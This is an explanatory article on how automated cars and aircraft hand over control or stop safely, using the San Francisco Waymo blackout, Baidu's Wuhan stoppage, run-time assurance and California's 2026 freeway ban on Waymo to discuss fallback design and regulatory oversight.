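Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She advised against staging extra failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Airlines can send their pilots to a simulator every year. Regulation 157 governs vehicle approval, so it cannot require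 motorists to train in a simulator, although a manufacturer could encourage owners to drive part of each motorway trip themselves.

The regulation also allows a car to reduce its steering support gradually after the driver takes over, so that the driver can get used to steering. But the car must not switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling speed. This presumably prevents drivers from thinking the car is still doing a task that is now theirs.

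Air France 447 is a warning about such confusion. The alternate law message indicated that protections had been lost, although some remained, and BEA thought the flying copilot might still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that quietly compensates for a growing problem can hide the problem until it is out of control. A gradual handover is probably safer if the car slows down but keeps doing the whole driving task until the driver is ready.

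Some functions can stay on because they don't leave anyone in doubt about who is driving. Regulation 157 requires emergency braking and stability control to remain available after the handover. An aircraft that has lost its speed readings could, in principle, keep a simple controller running to hold a safe nose angle and thrust setting, much as pilots do under the emergency procedure. Such a controller would have given the Air France crew time to think. It would need to work in turbulence and detect when its sensors were wrong, and the pilots would still have to take over eventually.

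Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she thought the response should be automatic and reliable. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the process should not be built. A car can stop, but doing so on a foggy motorway is risky. If it cannot reach the hard shoulder, the regulation allows it to stop in its lane, where the next driver may see it too late.

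## Stopping when no one can take over

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so when it withdraws it has to find a place to stop on its own. It can brake where it is, pull over, or drive on to a car park or depot. It can also wait for advice from a remote assistant. Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

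ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring an automated car to a stop and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest. In a straight stop the car brakes without steering, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow its lane. A car that brakes from 60 km/h at 4 metres per second squared travels about 35 metres. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a straight stop would leave it 3 metres to the side, mostly in the next lane.

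Reaching a better stopping place requires more driving by a system that has just detected a problem. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop immediately.

The danger of a stopped car depends largely on the traffic around it. In the first fog example, a car travelling at 80 km/h had slowed only to nearly 50 km/h when it hit a van stalled in its lane. A robotaxi that stops in its lane on that road could be hit the same way. On a street where everybody drives at 30 km/h, the cars behind need only 13 metres to stop, so the main risk may come from what the robotaxi blocks.

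SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024) consider this too narrow. They cite reports of robotaxis in San Francisco that obstructed emergency crews, often without moving dangerously. A car that stops to avoid a crash may still increase the risk to society. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, likewise argue that safety frameworks still concentrate on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping under uncertainty.

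### Bryant Walker Smith's minimum standard

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. SAE's standard lets the condition vary with the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the circumstances. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith argues that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, so if any stop the system can manage counts, every system that reliably stops is Level 4. Level 3 would then disappear, because its standard example has long been a car that merely stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond.

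Smith proposes replacing the term "minimal risk condition" with two terms. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the automated driving system (ADS). The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state a working ADS could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. He would define the expected condition as a stop outside the active traffic lanes, unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

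| What happens | Attainable | Expected | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

After the collision with the deer, the car should still stop in its lane, because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Smith nevertheless counts this as a failure of the ADS, though not necessarily a blameworthy one. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the standard for its car by leaving out a backup power supply.

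Smith concedes that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, and asks which side a brake actuator belongs on. Fog is similarly hard to classify. It is part of the surroundings, but it keeps the car from reaching the shoulder by blinding the sensors, which belong to the ADS. If a careful human driver could still creep to the shoulder, Smith's minimum standard would presumably require the ADS to do so too. The manufacturer would then have to build an ADS that retains some ability to drive outside its ODD, which is much more demanding than being able to brake.

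### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN rules replaced "minimal" with a weaker word, "mitigated". GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal, dated 18 February 2025, for the term "mitigated risk condition", and records that the drafters were still replacing uses of "minimal risk manoeuvre" in May 2026. Neither entry gives a reason for the change.

Accuracy may have been one reason for the prospective change from "minimal" to "mitigated". A car that has stopped in a traffic lane in fog has reduced its risk but hardly minimised it. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* calls the change unfortunate. "Minimal" at least prompts people to ask whether the car could have stopped somewhere safer, whereas almost any stop mitigates some risk.

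Under the new rules, every automated driving feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after it leaves its ODD, according to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the rules neither define an unsafe stopping place nor require manufacturers to report a stop in one. An authority that relies on manufacturers' reports would therefore learn about a car that failed to stop, but might not learn about one that stopped across a fire station's exit.

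### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services:

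| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Cars begin to meet dark signals and have no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends passenger service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

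At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all of the stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four successful crossings. The cars could usually handle the junctions, but the exceptions still did real harm.

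Mission Local (2025) described groups of up to five Waymos stalled at street corners. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. (SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.)

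Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timeline mostly supports him. The lights had been failing for five hours before the requests piled up, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo later said it did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars depend on answers to their requests that might not come for a long time.

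### Why the requests piled up

A car that waits a minute for a remote operator's confirmation inconveniences hardly anyone, but the wait gets longer when hundreds of cars request confirmation for the same reason. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

A fleet of 800 cars has 30 assistants who can each answer one request a minute, or 1,800 an hour in total. On an ordinary evening, each car requests help once an hour, so the assistants receive 800 requests an hour and about 13 cars are waiting at any moment. The requests have unrelated causes, so chance typically moves the hourly total by only about 30. The company appears to have more than twice the staff it needs.

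When the traffic lights go out, each moving car meets a dark one every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in four of them, which adds three requests an hour per car. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 3,200 requests an hour, but the assistants can answer only 1,800. After half an hour, about 300 cars are standing still. The number levels off at 350, because waiting cars make no new requests and the other 450 make only as many as the assistants can answer. By then, a car waits nearly 12 minutes for an answer.

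These cars are no more cautious than before, but under the withdrawal rule, the harm one car causes by standing down now depends on how many others stand down at the same time. The rule would have looked harmless if the company had tested it on single cars or in small power cuts.

The queue gets worse when cars block one another. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the assistants answer a blocked car first, it still can't move, and they have wasted a minute. They would need to know which car to release first, and Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting such requests are often inadequate.

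The imaginary company could employ 54 assistants, though 14 would be enough on ordinary evenings. It could instead send 350 cars to depots as soon as the lights fail. The same number of cars, 450, would still be moving, but the others would be parked in depots rather than stopped at junctions. Or it could program the cars to request confirmation less often. If they did so at only one dark signal in 20, the fleet would make 1,280 requests an hour, and the queue would disappear.

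### Waymo's remedy

Waymo mainly chose to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small. It now marks areas that have lost power, so that cars there can take the outage into account and cross intersections with dark signals "more decisively". It has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which should let it respond earlier.

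In effect, Waymo judged that less stopping would be safer. A check at any one junction is about as useful in a blackout as on a normal day, but it does much more harm. If assistants prevent one dangerous crossing in every 10,000 checks, and the cars had requested checks at a quarter of the 7,000 signals, the checks would have had about a one-in-six chance of preventing even one dangerous crossing that day, while an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

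The argument depends on that invented figure of one in 10,000. If assistants often tell cars to wait, removing the check is dangerous, particularly at a junction where human drivers are also unsure whose turn it is. Waymo's filing does not give the share of requests that assistants refused. The remedy would also do little if many cars stopped for another shared reason, such as smoke, because the map shows only power cuts and the new alert counts only requests about traffic signals.

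Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the blackout showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The UN working group has listed remote assistance as a subject for later. The UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the examples in the draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, are ordinary manoeuvres such as waiting to turn. An assessor testing one car for approval could judge every two-minute pause reasonable without seeing the queue.

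### The Baidu stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The police attributed this to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

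The police gave only a preliminary finding. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a failure in the cloud system, the central computers that the cars communicate with. An industry source suggested that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check, which stopped the cars as designed. Baidu had still not published the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

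Wuhan is useful evidence about what happens once cars have stopped, although their surroundings don't seem to have been the cause, as there was apparently no bad weather or power cut. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought the "safe stop" may not have taken account of what happens when many cars use it together. The shared cause was outside the cars in San Francisco and probably in Baidu's own system in Wuhan, but stationary cars filled the streets in both cities.

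Remote help was also of little use in Wuhan. One passenger said that the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls from the car and that it took more than 20 phone calls to reach customer service. Customer service told another passenger that the network had failed. If the connection is lost or the central system breaks down, the car has only its onboard systems.

China suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles after the stoppage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day and returned to three of the city's districts about four months later.

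### A simple controller in reserve

Aircraft engineers have developed a different fallback, called run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may have learned from data, runs the aircraft in normal conditions. A monitor checks whether its behaviour remains safe, and if not, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers have to prove that the monitor switches to the backup in time and that the backup is safe from then on, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

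The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for this method, F3269, in 2021. Its full title, as listed in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), refers to methods to "safely bound behavior" of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

Automated taxiing is a good test case because it combines a learned component with a simple one. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a system for an uncrewed aircraft. A camera on the wing films the area around the nose. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. If the network places the aircraft 5 metres too far to the left, the controller will steer it 5 metres too far to the right.

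Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing system that also follows the centreline with a neural network. They used a programming language to generate many variations of runway scenarios, ran them in a flight simulator and looked for cases where the aircraft failed to follow the line. They analysed these failures and used them to retrain the network. The retrained system performed better overall and no longer failed in several of the earlier cases.

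This is an improvement, but it does not guarantee safety in scenes that the search never generated. A backup controller is meant for those scenes, and the simplest one for taxiing would apply the brakes.

A monitor has to switch to braking before the aircraft's wheels approach the runway edge, because the aircraft can keep drifting sideways while it stops. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop if the monitor and brakes take one second to respond and the aircraft then slows at 2 metres per second squared. Its wheels would leave the runway once it is 20 metres from the centreline. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 3 metres sideways while it stops, so the monitor has to switch before it is 17 metres off. At 20 degrees it drifts 12 metres, so the monitor has to switch before it is 8 metres off.

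The monitor also needs its own measurement of the aircraft's position, for example from satellite navigation. If it used the network's estimate and that estimate was wrong, it could calculate a safe margin while the aircraft rolled onto the grass. A backup that steers also needs a separate measurement, or it would repeat the network's mistake.

### Why an aircraft cannot simply stop

Braking works as a backup only on the ground. An aeroplane stays up because air flows over its wings, and at a given wing angle the lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the lift to a quarter. The pilot or computer can make up for some of this by raising the nose, but only until the wings stall. A backup in flight therefore has to keep the aeroplane flying, clear of the ground and other aircraft, until somebody can land it.

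*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) works out safety requirements for Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test of this kind. A neural network would steer one aircraft back into formation with another. The run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

If the aircraft approaches its leader at 15 metres per second, and the backup takes one second to react and then reduces that speed by 3 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by another 53 metres before the aircraft stops closing in. To keep the two at least 150 metres apart, the monitor has to step in when the gap is just over 200 metres. Both aircraft are still flying afterwards, so the backup then has to maintain a safe distance, which is harder than holding a brake. Because a safety pilot would watch throughout, ready to take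 control, the test would show whether the backup can keep the aircraft safely apart until a person acts, but not whether it can manage if nobody does.

A car could carry a similar backup for its last few hundred metres. After a collision with a deer, a small separate radar and a simple controller that can only find the shoulder and stop there would let the ADS meet Smith's standard. The backup would not need a network connection or an available remote assistant, but it would have to work in the conditions that made the main system stop driving. Radar would still work in fog, but on ice the car would have no more grip under the backup than under the main system.

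## Who can order a system off the road, and back on

A backup controller can stop one car within seconds, but it cannot detect that hundreds of other cars are about to make the same mistake, so people outside the car have to notice that and act. For a robotaxi in California, these people may work for the company that runs it, the federal safety regulator NHTSA, the state's licensing authority or the local emergency services.

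| Who | Information available | Time needed to act | Stake in stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own software | Its sensors, its map and messages from the fleet | Seconds | None of its own; engineers decide how readily it stops |
| Operator | Records from every car, forecasts, calls from riders | Minutes to days | Loses fares, but avoids crashes, lawsuits and trouble with its permits |
| Safety regulator (NHTSA) | Company filings, complaints, answers to its questions | Weeks to months | Loses no fares, and faces criticism if a known defect injures somebody |
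| Licensing authority (California DMV) | The company's safety case and regular reports, incidents that become public | Days | Much the same, though it also wants the industry to grow |
| Local emergency officials | The fire, flood or police operation in front of them | Minutes | Get clear streets for their crews, but may remove a way out for residents |

In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. The district had no power to order the cars off the road, so it asked the company to stop driving at the times when pupils are usually picked up and dropped off. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. That December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over the school bus problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways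 after construction zone incidents*. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had failed. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

### California's rules of April 2026

The EU's approval authorities do most of their work before a car enters service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also issues permits in advance, but on 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that give it more ways to step in later. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather that the department can impose on a company when public safety requires them. It could, for example, keep a fleet off the road during flash flood warnings and let it run at other times. An authority that can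 only revoke a permit will probably hesitate longer to act, because it would have to end the service for every rider to deal with a problem on one kind of road.

The rules also create penalties. When a driverless car commits a moving violation, such as running a red light, the police can send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance". The DMV's announcement describes the notice as a way to make violations visible and does not mention a fine. If a company's cars violate an emergency exclusion zone, the DMV may impose a more serious penalty by restricting or suspending the company's permit, depending on the circumstances.

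Companies must now report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars. They no longer have to report every time a test driver switches off the automation, only the times when a malfunction or degradation kept the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old count gave little insight into safety.

The old count was flawed because it made a company look worse if its test drivers were careful. But the DMV will no longer hear about a test driver who takes over, perhaps as a precaution, because fog is thickening. That makes it harder to know how often a system comes close to its operating limits. The department also asks a company to describe how the evidence supports its safety case, but not to submit all of that evidence. It can request details of particular incidents, but it depends heavily on what the company has recorded.

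### Two minutes to clear an area

Local emergency officials can send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars, for instance around a fire. Cars inside must leave, and no more may enter until the closure ends. Companies have two minutes to act on the message.

Those two minutes are for directing the fleet to leave, and the cars then need time to drive out. The DMV changed its draft definition to match the underlying state law after commenters objected that the draft required more than the law did. If officials close an area with a radius of 500 metres, a car near the centre might have to drive 700 metres through the streets to get out. At 20 km/h this takes about two minutes, so the car could be out four minutes after the message. In a blackout, with traffic moving at 5 km/h, the drive alone would take more than eight minutes.

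During San Francisco's blackout, an order to leave would not have helped much if the cars still had to wait for a remote assistant before moving. Another new rule requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which might have done more for the dispatchers stuck on hold.

In a flood, an order to leave the zone could even be harmful, because the shortest way out may run through the deepest water. The Waymo that got stuck in an Atlanta car park had gone there to pull over for safety. Officials would do better to close flooded streets before cars enter them and let cars already on dry ground stay there.

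Police officers have an older way to stop a car: they raise a hand or drive in front of it. This works only if the car recognises the order. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. That same day, Waymo had finished a software update for hand signals at junctions. Six months earlier, there had been a collision after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. An electronic message avoids the recognition problem, but somebody has to send it, and a traffic break may be over before anybody has drawn a zone on a map.

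### Waymo and the construction zones

The freeway incidents of 2026 are a good test of how far a company can regulate itself, because Waymo twice restricted its own cars before the state did.

| Incidents | Who restricted freeway driving | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April | Waymo, after meetings that began on 20 April | Measures to improve awareness of closures and the response to them |
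| Seven cars in the Bay Area, on 18 May | Waymo, after a meeting on 19 May | Waymo finds the root causes and addresses them |
| Eleven between 1 October and 9 November | California DMV, on 11 November | Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action |

In April, the cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. In May, they drove between the cones that separated open lanes from closed ones. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA gives two causes for the May incidents. The software did not always recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If a lorry drifts towards the car, for example, the software may treat an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place to go, unless it gives enough weight to the people working there.

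One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his Waymo drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He saw construction signs and lights, and the car sped up. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're dead." The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

In May, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incidents, without waiting for a regulator. SFist (2026) pointed out that this left riders without a freeway route to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* quotes a company statement saying that Waymo had also voluntarily notified state and federal regulators.

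The recall took longer. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided a week later to recall all 3,871 driving systems that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Such a recall commits the company to a repair but does not by itself take any car off the road. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to help more.

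Public rides resumed later still, starting in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Up to this point, the company appeared to be acting as a careful operator should. It had stopped, looked for the cause, changed the software and returned in stages.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. The company then changed its approved scope of operation to keep the cars away from such lanes, as it had done for flooded roads in April. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters report in French. Such limits work only if the company knows in time which lanes are closed.

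Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways after seven incidents in one day, but it kept them on the freeways through eight incidents spread over five weeks. Perhaps it judged that scattered incidents were less likely to share a cause, though the danger to people working behind the cones is much the same either way.

### The order of 11 November

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment. The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and the car that tried to pass the highway patrol the next day. He also mentioned similar incidents on 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The new incidents came after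 Waymo's corrective actions, so the DMV had reason to doubt that another promise to fix the software would be enough.

The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It came five days after the second incident that Groveman cited, but the public did not learn of the order until 17 November. Waymo then said that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, which affected riders in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no power to require restrictions outside the state.

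The DMV had recently approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo, and on 14 August the California Public Utilities Commission approved the matching passenger safety plan in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Because the DMV could restrict freeway driving separately, it did not have to undo that expansion, and the cars kept running on ordinary streets.

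Before its driverless cars can return, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, as of 30 November, the cars were still off the freeways and Waymo had no final remedy. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

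### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo stresses that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything in the closed lanes. It calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points to its overall record, including 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the company describes recalls as standard steps in refining its technology as it takes on more complex driving.

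This argument has some merit, because a company that files recalls readily shouldn't look worse than one that hides its defects. Keeping Waymo off the freeways also has drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the pause could change the routes, length and price of trips, and some riders will presumably switch to a human driver, who is more likely to crash.

But an average is a poor measure of risk in rare conditions. Suppose that 0.1% of a fleet's miles run through construction zones, and that a car is 100 times as likely to injure somebody there as elsewhere. The fleet's overall injury rate rises by only 10%, which would be hard to notice in a record as good as Waymo's. The absence of injuries in 11 incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because if one incursion in 20 injured somebody, there would still be a 57% chance of no injuries in 11.

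Some of the criticism rests on weaker numbers. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), from the truckers' trade press, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of California's 572 automated-vehicle crashes in 2026 up to 19 November. Because this count isn't adjusted for mileage, it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles is falling.

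The California Teamsters, a union, want the state to revoke Waymo's licence, citing a "growing list of red flags", according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The union has an interest in drivers' jobs, and a complete ban would remove the cars from streets where they seem to crash less than people do. The strongest argument against Waymo is a narrower one, that the company had the data, chose its own remedy and decided for itself that the remedy was good enough, and its cars then drove into closed lanes again.

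### Why an honest operator may stop too late

An operator can have a conflict of interest even when it acts in good faith. Suppose a day of freeway service earns a company $100,000 and saves its riders time worth another $100,000. A serious crash in a construction zone would do $20 million of harm, of which the company would bear $5 million in compensation and lost business. Counting everybody's gains and losses, the service should stop when the chance of such a crash exceeds 1% a day, because 1% of $20 million is $200,000. The company's expected losses exceed its own gains only above 2%, so between 1% and 2% it makes money by continuing when it should stop.

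A licensing authority can change this calculation before it issues any order. If the company might also lose its permit after a crash, and that risk raised its expected loss to $10 million, its break-even point would also fall to 1%. At $15 million, it would fall to about 0.7%, and the company would stop somewhat too early. Much of the benefit of the DMV's new powers may therefore come from companies that restrict themselves to avoid an order.

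The authority has the opposite bias. Its officials will face questions if a robotaxi they allowed on the freeway hits a road worker, but hardly anybody will blame them if a tired person drives instead and crashes. So they might keep a restriction long after the cars have become safe enough. A clear standard for lifting restrictions would protect both sides, since the company would know what to prove and officials could point to the standard if something went wrong later.

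### How much proof is enough?

The DMV's stated conditions do not include a number, and it would be hard to choose one. There were 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about one every four days. If incidents happened independently and nothing had improved, the chance of going 11 days without one would be about 5%. Eleven days without an incident at the old mileage would be fairly good evidence of some improvement, but similar evidence of a tenfold improvement would take about 110 days.

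But the driverless cars are off the freeways, and Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If the test cars cover a tenth of the former mileage, the 11 days become nearly four months and the 110 days become three years. Incidents also tend to cluster, as on 19 April and 18 May, so a quiet spell is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

Counting construction zones would make more sense than counting days. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 goes wrong, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. It could collect them quickly by sending test cars to construction zones, and add simulations of unusual layouts. The encounters would have to be varied, because 3,000 passes through the same construction zone would prove little. The specialists would also have to record every case in which they took over,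 including those where the car might have corrected itself.

The DMV would still be judging Waymo on evidence that Waymo supplies. The department could check some of that evidence against highway agencies' records of lane closures, which would reveal encounters the company had left out.

### Jeffrey Tumlin's proposal

All these restrictions respond to something that has gone wrong. Jeffrey Tumlin, a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, has proposed that regulators consider in advance how many automated vehicles should be on the streets at different times, in different places and in different weather.

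The effect of a fleet limit depends on its size. In the imaginary blackout, 350 of the fleet's 800 cars were stuck at junctions, so a limit of 450 would have lost riders almost no trips. A limit of 200 would have removed another 250 cars that were still working, which at two trips an hour each is 500 trips an hour.

The best limit would vary with the time of day. A regulator could allow more cars relative to the traffic at two in the morning than at five in the afternoon, because at two a stopped car obstructs fewer people and human drivers are at their most dangerous. Weather is harder to handle because it can change faster than a company can bring its cars in.

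California's DMV can already restrict fleet size and the weather cars can drive in when public safety requires it. It would need to know how many assistants a company has and how often its cars ask for help to set sensible limits in advance, and Waymo declined to give San Francisco its staffing ratio. A simpler rule might tie the number of cars to the number of assistants on duty, based on how much help the cars would need in a blackout rather than on an ordinary evening. The company could then decide whether to hire more people or run fewer cars.

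The main objection is that some people depend on these cars most when other transport has failed. Somebody who is blind or doesn't own a car may have no other way to leave a district during a wildfire. If 60 robotaxis each make two trips an hour out of the area with two passengers, they move 240 people an hour. A limit that takes the robotaxis off the road would leave those people waiting for a bus that might not come.

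The same cars could also trap others. If the only road out has one lane and carries 600 cars an hour with two people in each, a robotaxi that blocks it for 15 minutes holds up 300 people. If robotaxis make 120 trips an hour and each trip has a 1% chance of causing such a blockage, they would hold up about 360 people an hour, or 36 if the chance is 0.1%. While the fire is hours away, a 15-minute delay is much less serious than having no way out, but it could be fatal when the flames are close to the road.

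California's exclusion zones do not allow such distinctions, because every driverless car has to leave and none may come back in to collect people. Officials can only choose where to draw the boundary. They could close the streets that fire engines need and any single-lane road out, while leaving other streets open for pick-ups. To do that, they would need to know before the fire how often a company's cars get stuck in smoke or heavy traffic, and only the company has those records.
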